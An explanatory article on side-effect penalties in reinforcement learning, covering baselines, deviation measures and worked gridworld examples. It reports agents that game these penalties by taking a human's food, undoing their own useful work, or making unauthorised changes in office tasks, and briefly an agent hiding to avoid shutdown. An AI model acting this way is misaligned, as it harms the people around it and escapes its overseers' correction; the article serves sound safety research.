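# How side-effect penalties can reward an AI agent for interfering with others or undoing its own work

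## What a side-effect penalty is made of

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an AI agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A side-effect penalty, also called an impact penalty or impact regularizer, is a term that designers subtract from this reward so that the agent will do its task without changing more of the world than the task requires. The penalty grows with the distance between the current state of the world and a reference state called the baseline. If the baseline is poorly chosen, the agent may gain by stopping harmless things that other people are doing (interference) or by undoing the useful result of its own work (offsetting).

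### The vase and the omelette

The usual illustration comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the ways machine learning systems could cause accidents. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the direct route is quicker and breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such thing in advance. A reward function that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest. Amodei and colleagues also expected unplanned changes to be bad on average, because the existing state of a room or an office may already reflect what people want.

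The same failure occurs in language-model agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It counted every change the user had not authorised, such as a comment on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer. Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The benchmark compares the agent's actions with a list of permitted ones, which somebody has to write for each task. A side-effect penalty is an attempt to discourage unwanted changes without such a list.

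The penalty cannot simply forbid damage, though. The blog article *AI Safety* (Krakovna, 2018) defines a side effect as a disruption of the agent's surroundings that its objective did not require. The research paper behind the article, *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), compares breaking the vase with breaking an egg to make an omelette. Both are irreversible, but the robot could have walked around the vase with little delay, whereas making an omelette requires breaking eggs. A strict rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state would rule out the omelette, however large the reward.

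A penalty is more flexible, because the agent can weigh it against the task reward. The agent will break eggs to make an omelette because the reward exceeds the penalty, but it won't break a vase just to save a few seconds. This works only if the penalty and the reward are in the right proportion. If a shortcut were valuable enough, the agent would break the vase and accept the penalty.

### The formula

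The mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each time step the world is in some state, meaning a full description of everything that could matter, such as where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. The agent chooses an action, the world moves to a new state (with certainty or with some probability), and the agent receives a reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away is worth 0.81 now.

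The most important action for a side-effect penalty is the no-op, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) assume in *Conservative Agency* that the agent always has a no-op available.

With a side-effect penalty, the agent's total reward at step t is

rₜ − β · d(Sₜ; S′ₜ)

where rₜ is the task reward, Sₜ is the current state and S′ₜ is the baseline state. The function d is the deviation measure, which gives the distance of the current state from the baseline, and β is a positive number that the designer picks. An earlier version, from Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, has the same shape: U = u − μR, with u for the goal (filtering spam, say), R for the impact on the world and μ in the place of β. They put an upper bound on u and none on R, so that a powerful AI could not justify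 an enormous impact by an enormous gain on its task. The form has spread beyond robots and vases. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts β times a harm rate, which it measures against a reference action, and uses the choice between surgery and gentler treatment as an example.

One of the test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) shows what β has to do. The agent moves one cell at a time on a grid, and a box blocks its way to a goal cell. It can push the box down, which is the shorter route but leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner, or push it to the right, which takes longer but leaves it movable. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every step. A performance score that the agent never observes subtracts a further 10 points if the box ends in the corner.

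Krakovna and colleagues report performance scores of 35 for the short route and 43 for the long one. The short route's score includes the hidden 10-point deduction, so the agent collects 45 points by the short route and 43 by the long one. Without a side-effect penalty, it therefore corners the box to gain 2 points. To prevent this, β times the extra deviation from cornering the box must total more than 2 over the whole episode. But both routes move the box, so if β is very large, the agent does best by staying where it is.

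Designers mostly find β by trial and error. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, used the highest value at which the agent still completed its task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that the range of useful values can be narrow, so a designer who lowers β in fixed steps may jump from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it behaves unsafely.

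### Three baselines

Besides β, the formula leaves open which state to use as the baseline and how to measure deviation from it. Amodei and colleagues had already mentioned two candidate baselines, the initial state and the outcome of a passive policy, and warned that an agent penalised for any distance from the initial state would resist changes from every source. Krakovna and colleagues (2018, revised 2019) studied the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and traced interference and offsetting to the choice of baseline.

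The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state the world would be in now if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing instead of its last one.

Suppose a robot starts work at noon in a room with a wall clock and a cup on the table, and at 12:05 it moves the cup to a shelf. At 12:10, the three baselines are different states of the room. Under the starting-state baseline, the clock shows 12:00 and the cup is on the table. Under the inaction baseline, the clock shows 12:10 and the cup is still on the table. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the clock shows 12:10 and the cup is on the shelf, because the robot moved it several steps ago and this baseline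 replaces only the latest action with inaction.

Later work considers the same three baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) discusses them all before adopting the stepwise one. Side-effect penalties use the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that other fields also compare an agent with inaction, but to judge how well it performs.

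### Three deviation measures

The obvious way to measure deviation is to list some variables and add up how much they differ. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested using millions or even billions of them, including the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, hoping that no AI could gain much power without disturbing some of them. The result depends heavily on how the world is described. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a spinning fan is either a constant part of the room or a constantly changing one, depending on the variables. This sum also ignores the direction of a change, so saving a vase that would have broken is penalized as much as breaking one that would have survived.

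The measures researchers now discuss most are based on what the agent could still do. Two of them use reachability, R(x; y), which is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y by the best route. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there.

Unreachability is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state:

d = 1 − R(Sₜ; S′ₜ)

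Relative reachability takes every possible state s in turn and finds how much harder s is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. It then averages these losses over all n states:

d = (1/n) Σₛ max(R(S′ₜ; s) − R(Sₜ; s), 0)

The 2018 paper used the sum and not the average, which changes only the scale of β.

Attainable utility replaces states with goals. The designer supplies m other reward functions, and Vᵢ(x) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect from state x if it pursued goal i alone. The deviation is the average change in these values:

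d = (1/m) Σᵢ |Vᵢ(S′ₜ) − Vᵢ(Sₜ)|

Turner and colleagues apply this to actions. They compare the values after the agent's action with the values after a no-op, add up the differences, and divide by the total value attainable after the no-op. The goals need not resemble what the designer wants, and Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random in their experiments. Their scaling also makes the effect of β (which they write as λ) easy to calculate. Reaching the goal cell earns 1 point and ends the episode, which reduces the value of every other goal to zero, so the scaled penalty is exactly λ. At their default λ of 0.67, the agent keeps 0.33 of a point for finishing, and when λ is above 1 it never finishes.

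An example with two vases shows how the measures differ. It has four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The baseline is the state with both whole, from which the agent can reach all four. After breaking the first vase, the agent can reach only its current state and the state with both broken. It has lost two of the four states, so with γ = 1 relative reachability is 2/4, or 0.5. If it then breaks the second vase, it can reach only its current state, and relative reachability rises to 3/4. Unreachability is 1 after the first vase breaks and stays at 1 after the second, since the agent cannot return to the baseline in either case.

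Unreachability gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred, because it depends only on the agent's path back to a single state and is at its maximum once no path exists. An agent whose task requires one irreversible step then has no reason to avoid any others. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to break an egg to make an omelette and would receive no larger penalty for setting the kitchen on fire. The same problem is less obvious with the box in the gridworld. After the agent pushes the box to the right, it can push it back, but it then stands on the wrong side of the box, and agent and box can never both be where they started. Unreachability is therefore at its maximum whether or not the box is in the corner.

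Relative reachability does keep rising as the agent breaks more vases, but it levels off fast. With n independent vases there are 2ⁿ states, and after breaking k vases the agent can reach only 1/2ᵏ of those states. The deviation is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and about 0.999 for ten, so breaking another ninety adds almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback. Attainable utility with one goal for each vase rises by 1/n with every vase broken, but only because the designer chose those goals.

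Choosing the goals brings back part of the original difficulty. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system will prefer releasing a small amount of toxic waste to releasing a larger amount of oxygen, and no value of β corrects this. Attainable utility could distinguish the two if its goals reflected how much people mind each kind of waste, but the designer would have to specify those preferences and could get them wrong.

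### Discounting, and losses against all changes

An agent's behavior under a given baseline also depends on whether reachability is discounted. Without discounting (γ = 1), only whether the agent can reach a state matters, so unreachability doesn't penalize a change the agent can reverse. With discounting, the time needed to reverse the change matters too. If a robot moves a chair and would need three steps to restore the room, unreachability is 0 at γ = 1 and about 0.03 at γ = 0.99. The penalty applies at every step while the chair is out of place, so over a hundred steps it adds up to about 3β, where β is the penalty's weight. This may be more than the reward the agent would lose by moving the chair back.

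The other setting is whether to penalise only losses or all changes. Relative reachability in its standard form penalises only losses, because the "max" in its formula turns every gain into zero. Attainable utility uses an absolute value, so it penalises gains as well. Either measure can be used with either option. In the two-vase example, breaking a vase takes the agent closer to the states in which that vase is broken, and only an all-changes measure adds this gain to the penalty.

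| Deviation from "both vases whole" | One broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability, losses only, γ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Relative reachability, losses only, γ = 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Relative reachability, all changes, γ = 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Attainable utility, one goal per vase | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The losses-only and all-changes measures give similar numbers here, but the choice between them matters more when an action mainly opens up options. Turner and colleagues defend penalising all changes with the example of an agent that expects its operators to shut it down unless it acts. If it hides, it can pursue every goal better than it could when switched off. A losses-only measure gives no penalty for hiding, while an all-changes measure gives a large one. However, an all-changes measure can also penalise welcome changes. Lindner and colleagues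 mention an agent that discovers how to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while doing its job. An all-changes measure would penalise the agent for this discovery to the extent that it opened up new options.

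## Starting-state baselines and the incentive to interfere

The starting state is the simplest baseline to compute because the designer only has to record the world once. The inaction baseline requires simulating events that never happened, and Krakovna and colleagues accept that information about the starting state can be much easier to get. Leike and colleagues proposed using a past state like this instead of the inaction baseline, provided that people consider that state desirable.

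### When only the agent changes things

The starting-state baseline works well in a room where nothing moves unless the robot moves it, because the robot caused any difference between the room now and the room at the start. The starting-state and inaction baselines are then the same, as in the gridworld with the box. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) ran an agent in such a room, with a vase on the direct path to a door. They penalized it for any change from the initial values of a few features, such as the number of broken vases, and it walked around the vase.

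Turner and colleagues point out that a starting-state penalty can penalize an agent for the normal movement of a wall clock's hands. If the clock is out of reach, this has no effect on the agent's choices, because the clock adds the same amount to the penalty whatever the agent does. If the agent can take out the battery, stopping the clock at 12:01 may reduce its penalty for hours.

Some test environments consist almost entirely of such changes. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a grid on which patterns of living cells grow, oscillate and die by fixed rules, while objects called spawners add new cells at random. They note that a starting-state baseline needs no computation but counts all of these natural dynamics as side effects. An agent with this baseline would be penalized for the cells that a spawner adds. It could reduce the penalty by pushing crates into a fence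 around the spawner, whether or not its task required this.

Early discussions called this incentive to interfere "clinginess". In *Low-impact agency*, a review of research on the subject, Naiff and Goel (2023) set the starting-state baseline aside because of it. They doubt that anyone would want that much stagnation in the real world.

### The Sushi gridworld

Krakovna and colleagues built a small environment to isolate the incentive to interfere. A conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish to a hungry human at its right-hand end. The belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions, and the human eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent can move in four directions or stay still, and it can push the dish off the belt. It gets 50 points for reaching a goal cell, which ends the episode, and there is no penalty for moving. The fastest path to the goal leaves the dish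 alone, while a longer path lets the agent push it off the belt.

The dish has nothing to do with the task, so an agent without a side-effect penalty has no reason to touch it. If the agent takes the dish away once a penalty is added, the penalty caused the interference.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows where the incentive comes from. It leaves out the agent's own position and gives the dish ten possible places: four belt squares, five floor squares, and the human's stomach. At the start the dish is on the first belt square, and the agent can reach all ten states. Once the human has eaten the dish, the agent can reach only one, so the deviation is 9/10 under relative reachability with γ = 1 and the starting state as the baseline. If the agent pushes the dish onto the floor, it can still move the dish to any floor square, put it back on either of the last two belt squares,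 or let the human have it. It can no longer put the dish on the first two belt squares, so the deviation is 2/10.

Now suppose that the agent still needs ten steps to reach its goal when the dish gets to the human, and that taking the dish would add two steps. With β = 1, the agent loses 10 × 0.9 = 9 points in penalties if it leaves the dish alone. If it takes the dish, it loses 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 points in penalties, plus a little under 1 point because the 50-point task reward arrives two steps later and is discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. The agent therefore gains nearly 6 points by taking the human's lunch. Doubling β more than doubles this gain, so a designer who raises β to protect the vases also strengthens the incentive to take the food.

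In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna explained that a penalty with a starting-state baseline doesn't distinguish the agent's effects from other events. The agent receives the same penalty whether the human eats the sushi or the agent destroys it. The inaction baseline already includes the human eating the sushi, so the agent receives no penalty for letting that happen.

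Attainable utility has the same weakness. In a gridworld that Turner and colleagues used, a pallet moves towards a human while the agent has an unrelated goal cell to reach. The agent can block the pallet by touching it, and the version that used the starting state as its baseline acted to stop the pallet. In a factory, such an agent would get in the workers' way.

### Why unreachability shows no interference here

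Unreachability doesn't produce the same behavior in the Sushi gridworld, even though nobody can return an eaten dish to the start of the belt. The belt moves after the agent's first action, and the agent can't return the dish to the first square with everything else in place. Because the agent can't preserve the starting state whatever it does, the deviation is 1 whether the human eats the dish or the agent takes it. As with the clock that is out of reach, the agent can't change its penalty per step.

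The blog post *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* compares this constant penalty to one for movement and says that unreachability avoids interference here "arguably, for the wrong reason". Krakovna told AXRP that the result was an artifact of the gridworld.

The incentive to interfere is hidden in the belt example but shows up when a human is about to eat a sandwich on a table. If the human eats it, unreachability rises to 1 and stays there, giving the agent a penalty of 10β over ten steps. If the agent picks the sandwich up first and could put everything back in three steps, the penalty over ten steps is only 0.3β, the same per-step penalty as for the out-of-place chair.

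Some experimental evidence also supports this. In 2018, Krakovna reported that an agent penalized for making the starting state unreachable took the sushi off the belt, although it earned no reward for doing so. That version of the gridworld had no goal cell. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* attributes convergence problems in training to the lack of any reward. The researchers solved these problems by adding the goal. The 2018 result is therefore fairly weak evidence that the unreachability penalty causes interference, but the later result gives no reason to think the penalty is safe.

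### A formal definition

For some time researchers had only examples of interference, until Krakovna and colleagues defined it in a 2020 paper. Their definition starts from a default policy, a rule for choosing actions that represents what happens if the agent has no task, such as always taking the no-op. The agent should depart from this policy only to do its task.

To find out whether the agent has any other motive, set the task reward to zero in every state. Only the auxiliary reward then remains, meaning the term that the designer added to discourage side effects. A side-effect penalty is an auxiliary reward equal to −β · d. The value of a policy π without a task is

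W(π) = E[Σₖ γᵏ · r_aux(Sₖ)]

where r_aux is the auxiliary reward, Sₖ is the state after k steps under π, and E stands for the expected value. There is an interference incentive if some policy has a higher W, measured from the starting state, than the default policy has.

In the simplified restaurant, over the ten steps after the dish would have reached the human, doing nothing earns −9 without discounting and taking the dish earns −2, so there is an interference incentive. If the designer uses unreachability in the Sushi gridworld, every policy earns the same amount per step, so no policy earns more than the default and, by this definition, there is no interference incentive.

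The definition applies whether or not the default outcome is good. If a vase is about to fall off a shelf by itself, and an agent with no task catches it to avoid a penalty, the agent is interfering. Krakovna and colleagues accept this. They argue that the default policy can have bad outcomes, but the agent doesn't cause them, so they are not side effects of its actions. Someone who wants the agent to save vases can make that the task.

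Chance events are a harder problem. In an example from the 2020 paper, a human walks into a room and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere in those cases or break the vase itself in the others. An average over the possible outcomes can't distinguish these cases, because it is the same in both. Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's effects with what would have happened given the same chance events. In a simulation, one can do this by fixing the random seed, the number from which the program generates its chance events, but they saw no clear way to do it elsewhere.

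### Rewards for keeping options open

An agent can have an incentive to interfere even if nobody tells it to compare the world with the starting state. The 2020 paper shows this with a reward for future tasks. Side effects matter, on its account, because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room can't put flowers in it afterwards. The basic future-task reward is

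r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach one particular goal state, and Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of that state from s. F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as an equally likely goal. They interpret γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step, so D(s) is 1 − γ if the task hasn't ended and 1 if it has.

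Apart from the factors β and D, this is the average reachability of all states, with no baseline. When γ = 1 and nothing happens by chance, anything the agent can reach now was also reachable from the start, so relative reachability with a starting-state baseline equals a fixed number minus the average reachability. In the simplified restaurant, the average is 0.1 after the human has eaten and 0.8 with the dish on the floor. Subtracting these from 1 gives the deviations found before, 0.9 and 0.2.

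A two-state example from the same paper shows exactly when the future-task reward causes interference. The world starts in state x₀. Action a leads irreversibly to state x₁, and action b keeps the world in x₀. The default policy always chooses a. Here x₀ can stand for the dish on the belt, x₁ for the eaten dish, a for doing nothing and b for stopping the belt.

There are two possible future tasks: task 0 is to be in x₀ and task 1 is to be in x₁. From x₀, the agent has already achieved task 0 and is one step away from task 1, so V₀ = 1 and V₁ = γ. From x₁, task 0 is impossible and task 1 is complete, so V₀ = 0 and V₁ = 1. The auxiliary reward at each step is therefore

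r_aux(x₀) = β(1 − γ)(F(0) + γF(1))

r_aux(x₁) = β(1 − γ)F(1)

The default policy spends the first step in x₀ and all later steps in x₁. The interfering policy stays in x₀ forever. The later steps have a combined weight of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), and the 1 − γ cancels:

W(default) = r_aux(x₀) + γβF(1)

W(interfering) = r_aux(x₀) + γβ(F(0) + γF(1))

The interfering policy is better when F(0) + γF(1) is greater than F(1), which is the same as

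F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1)

With γ = 0.9, β = 1 and a weight of 0.5 on each task, the condition is 0.5 > 0.05, so it holds. The default policy is worth 0.545 and the interfering policy is worth 0.95. Staying in x₀ keeps both tasks possible and delays one of them by one step, while moving to x₁ gives up the other permanently. To remove the incentive, the designer would have to put at least 91% of the weight on task 1, or about 99% if γ = 0.99.

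In the Sushi gridworld, an agent with the basic future-task reward took the dish. Krakovna and colleagues then changed the reward so that the agent gained nothing from tasks that would have become impossible by default. They proved that this change removes the incentive to interfere when nothing happens by chance.

Maximizing empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its environment, causes interference for the same reason. Amodei and colleagues define empowerment as the maximum mutual information between the agent's future actions and its future state. Mutual information is how much one reveals about the other. An agent in a locked room has low empowerment unless it has the key. In a world without chance events, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can bring about in the time allowed. If there is time for all the moves in the simplified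 restaurant, empowerment is 3 bits with the dish on the floor (eight states) and 0 bits after the human has eaten (one state). An agent that maximizes empowerment would therefore take the dish.

Amodei and colleagues considered the opposite use of empowerment, penalizing it to limit the agent's influence. They warned that an agent might then destroy a vase to remove its option of breaking it later. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalizing only a loss of empowerment relative to a baseline, but empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reach, not which ones. An agent that broke a vase might therefore receive no penalty if it gained as many options with the sushi as it lost with the vase.

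### Reset policies and inferred preferences

Some methods use the starting state for other purposes and may inherit the problem. One comes from robotics, where a person often has to put everything back after each of a robot's practice attempts. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a second policy to do this. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy earns reward for returning to states in which an attempt is likely to begin, such as a walking robot standing upright. Before each forward action, the program checks the reset policy's estimate of how well it could recover afterwards, and the reset policy takes over if the estimate is below a threshold. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78%.

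The robots in these experiments worked alone, at simulated tasks such as catching a ball in a cup or pushing a puck. Krakovna and colleagues classify the method as using the starting-state baseline, because the reset policy's estimate measures how quickly the agent can return to its starting state. An irreversible event lowers this estimate whether the robot or somebody else causes it. In a restaurant, the estimate could fall as a dish approached a customer, and the reset policy would then take over and try to retrieve the dish. Krakovna and colleagues object similarly to methods that require a known safe region to stay within reach, since another agent may block the path to it.

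Shah and colleagues use the starting state as evidence of what people want. If people have lived in a house for some time and a fragile vase is still whole, they have probably taken care not to break it. The algorithm models what a person might have done before the robot arrived and searches for the reward function that makes the observed state most likely. The robot then maximizes a weighted sum of this inferred reward and its task reward. Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to cause interference in changing environments because it uses the starting state as a baseline.

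One test by Shah and colleagues goes against this expectation. A toy train runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The agent with a simple penalty for departing from the initial features broke the train immediately, to keep it in the same place. If all features count equally, this reduces the penalty, because a running train differs from the starting state in two features (it has left one position and occupies another), while a train broken at its starting position differs in only one. The agent with inferred preferences left the train alone. It had inferred that broken trains were bad, and it had put no weight on the train's position, which changed often and didn't help explain the state of the room.

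That test used one small gridworld, and the researchers supplied both the features and the rules of movement. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that the inferred reward will usually favor the status quo and so conflict with tasks that require change. In another of their tests, the robot found two apples in a basket near some apple trees, inferred that people wanted apples in the basket, and harvested more without being told to. If someone tried to eat one of those apples, the same inferred reward would give the robot a reason to stop them.

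## Inaction baselines and the incentive to undo useful work

An inaction baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted. With this baseline, the agent has no reason to take the human's sushi, but it can gain by undoing its own work when the task is to prevent something. Suppose the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that would otherwise have broken. The saved vase is a difference from the baseline, so the agent can then reduce its penalty by letting the vase break.

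### The world without the agent

In a Markov decision process, "doing nothing" can mean taking the no-op at every step. Naiff and Goel define the baseline as the result of applying the no-op t times to the starting state. This gives a single state for each time step if the environment is deterministic, and a probability distribution over states otherwise.

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. They imagine a start signal that travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives and the AI starts, and ¬X is the event that the gas blocks it. The AI's impact is the difference between what one would expect of the world given X and given ¬X. One of their formulas takes a long list of variables V and finds the set of values w whose probability changes most:

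R = max_w |P(V = w | X) − P(V = w | ¬X)|

The wire gives ¬X a nonzero probability, since P(V = w | ¬X) would otherwise be undefined. That probability can be tiny, so the designers can still count on having a working AI.

In a gridworld the two versions agree, because a no-op has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. A real machine that is on but idle still uses electricity, and people may notice that it is running. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore leave the AI's own power consumption out of the variables. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so nobody outside can tell whether it has started, so any visible impact must come from its decisions. But people who find the AI switched off will probably try again to start it, and the world given ¬X would soon contain a running AI too.

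Krakovna and colleagues use the name "inaction baseline" for both versions. In their experiments with relative reachability, they gave the agent a perfect model of what a no-op would do in each state. For the later future-task method, they let the agent estimate this from the no-ops it had tried, and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had never tried one. In their small gridworlds, this worked about as well as an exact baseline.

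### Why the agent leaves the sushi alone

In the simplified restaurant, an agent with the starting-state baseline gained nearly 6 points by taking the human's lunch. Under the inaction baseline, the dish is also eaten in the baseline state, from the moment it would have reached the human. If the agent leaves the dish alone, the actual state matches the baseline and the deviation is 0. If the agent has put the dish on the floor, the deviation under relative reachability with γ = 1 is also 0, because the agent can still let the human have the dish and so has lost no options. Taking the dish therefore gains the agent nothing, and the delay loses it a little under 1 point.

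A measure that penalizes all changes makes taking the dish much worse. With the dish on the floor, the agent can reach seven states that it could not have reached by default. The deviation is 7/10, so with β = 1 the penalty over twelve steps is 8.4 points.

The same reasoning applies to any deviation measure that is never negative and is 0 when the two states are identical. In a deterministic environment, an agent that always takes the no-op is in the baseline state at every step, so its total penalty is 0, the lowest possible. An agent without a task therefore can't do better than this default policy, which is the condition for having no interference incentive.

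The default outcome may still be bad, as when a vase falls off a shelf by itself. In the LessWrong discussion of *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which Krakovna posted as Vika (2020), one reader suggested that the penalty should depend on how good the default is, so that the agent would preserve good defaults and depart from bad ones. Krakovna replied that specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, which impact measures are generally meant to avoid.

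### A reference agent for future tasks

To stop the future-task reward from causing interference, Krakovna and colleagues added a second, imaginary agent.

Suppose the real agent is in state s after T steps. The program runs the default policy from the starting state for the same number of steps and arrives at the baseline state s′. It then draws a future task i, which is to reach some goal state, and imagines two agents setting out for that goal by the best route. The real agent starts from s and the reference agent starts from s′. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the reward of 1 comes only when both are there. If nothing happens by chance and the two journeys take n and n′ steps, the value of the task is

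Vᵢ(s, s′) = γ^max(n, n′)

If the goal would have been impossible by default, n′ is infinite and the task is worth 0 whatever the real agent does, so the agent gains nothing by keeping the task possible. If the real agent has made impossible a goal that was possible by default, n is infinite and it loses the value of that task. The real agent gets no extra reward for being closer to the goal than the reference agent, because it has to wait for the reference agent to reach the goal too.

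In the two-state example, the basic reward gave 0.545 to the default policy, which moves the world from x₀ to x₁, and 0.95 to the interfering policy, which keeps it in x₀. Under the new rule, with the same numbers, the task of being in x₀ is worth nothing from the second time step on, because the reference agent is in x₁ from then on. The task of being in x₁ is worth 1 to an agent already there and 0.9 to an agent one step away. The default policy is still worth 0.545, but the interfering policy is now worth only 0.5.

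Krakovna and colleagues prove this in general as their Proposition 2. If nothing happens by chance, then for every policy π and default policy π′,

W(π) ≤ W(π′)

where W is the value of a policy when there is no task reward. The proof takes one step:

W(π) = Σ_T γᵀ(1 − γ)β Σᵢ F(i) γ^max(n, n′)

≤ Σ_T γᵀ(1 − γ)β Σᵢ F(i) γ^n′ = W(π′)

Here n and n′ depend on the time T and the task i. The inequality holds because max(n, n′) is at least n′, and raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power never makes it larger. The last equality holds because an agent that follows the default policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so n = n′.

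The factor 1 − γ appears at every step, so the proof covers only episodes that don't end. An agent that can end the episode collects all the remaining weight at once. If it ends the episode before the human has eaten the sushi, its future-task reward can be higher than under the default policy.

In a world without chance events, the method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. The larger exponent gives the smaller power, so γ^max(n, n′) is the smaller of γⁿ and γ^n′. For the same goal state, relative reachability penalizes the loss

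max(γ^n′ − γⁿ, 0) = γ^n′ − min(γⁿ, γ^n′)

The future-task value is therefore γ^n′ minus the relative reachability loss. The agent can't influence γ^n′, which depends only on the baseline, so it maximizes the value by minimizing the loss. For example, with γ = 0.9, n′ = 2 and n = 5, γ^n′ is 0.81, the loss is 0.22 and the value is 0.59.

Naiff and Goel rewrite the method as a penalty and split the value into two factors, γ^n′ and γ^max(n − n′, 0). The first factor weights the second, so a delay matters less for goals that were already far away. A three-step delay reduces the value by 0.22 if the goal was two steps away by default, but by 0.03 if it was twenty steps away.

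### Chance events

Both proofs assume that doing nothing has exactly one outcome, but it has two in the example of the visitor who knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Suppose that only the vase's condition matters and that the agent can break the vase but not mend it. The agent can then reach two states if the vase is whole and one if it is broken. Under relative reachability with γ = 1, a broken vase therefore has a deviation of 0.5 from a baseline in which the vase is whole.

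If the program draws the chance events in the comparison world separately, the real vase will be broken and the comparison vase whole in 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, of cases. An agent that does nothing then has an expected deviation of 0.045 at every step after the visit. If it keeps the visitor away from the vase, the real vase always stays whole and the deviation is 0. The agent therefore scores better by interfering, even though the baseline is inaction.

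Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities has the same weakness as any average over outcomes. If the vase is the only variable, an agent that keeps the visitor out and breaks the vase itself one time in ten counts as having no more impact than one that does nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the same random seed in both worlds, which removes the incentive to interfere but works only in a simulation. If a visitor knocks over the real vase, the visitor also knocks over the comparison vase, so doing nothing always has a deviation of 0.

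### The vase on the conveyor belt

So far the agent has had no task. An agent with a task must depart from the baseline to earn its reward, and it may then have a reason to return to it.

Krakovna and colleagues isolate this incentive by putting a vase on a conveyor belt. If nobody touches the vase, it falls off the end and breaks. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off the belt and loses no points for moving. Each episode lasts 20 steps. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off and leave it somewhere safe.

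The vase breaks in the baseline, so a rescued vase differs from the baseline for the rest of the episode. The agent can take the vase off the belt, collect the 50 points, and then remove this difference by putting the vase back so that it breaks. It keeps the points because the reward depends only on taking the vase off the belt.

To see how much the agent gains in a hypothetical case, suppose the penalty is 2 points for every step on which the world differs from the baseline, and the world counts as back at the baseline once the vase is on the belt again.

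| What the agent does | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the vase and keeps it safe for 18 steps | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| Rescues the vase and puts it back after 3 steps | 50 | 6 | 44 |

The agent gains 30 points by undoing its own work, and a larger penalty increases this gain. At 3 points per step, keeping the vase safe leaves the agent with −4 points, which is worse than never touching it. Putting it back leaves the agent with 41. A smaller penalty reduces the gain but doesn't remove it, because the agent loses no points by putting the vase back. Longer episodes also make the problem worse. If the vase had to stay safe for 98 steps at 2 points each, the agent would end with −146 points for keeping it safe, but still 44 for putting it back.

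### Penalties that avoid offsetting here

Whether the agent puts the vase back depends partly on the deviation measure. In the simplified restaurant, we can replace the sushi with a vase and "eaten" with "broken". If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks, and the agent can reach only that one state. If it rescues the vase, it can reach eight states, including the one with the broken vase, because it can always put the vase back on the belt and let it fall.

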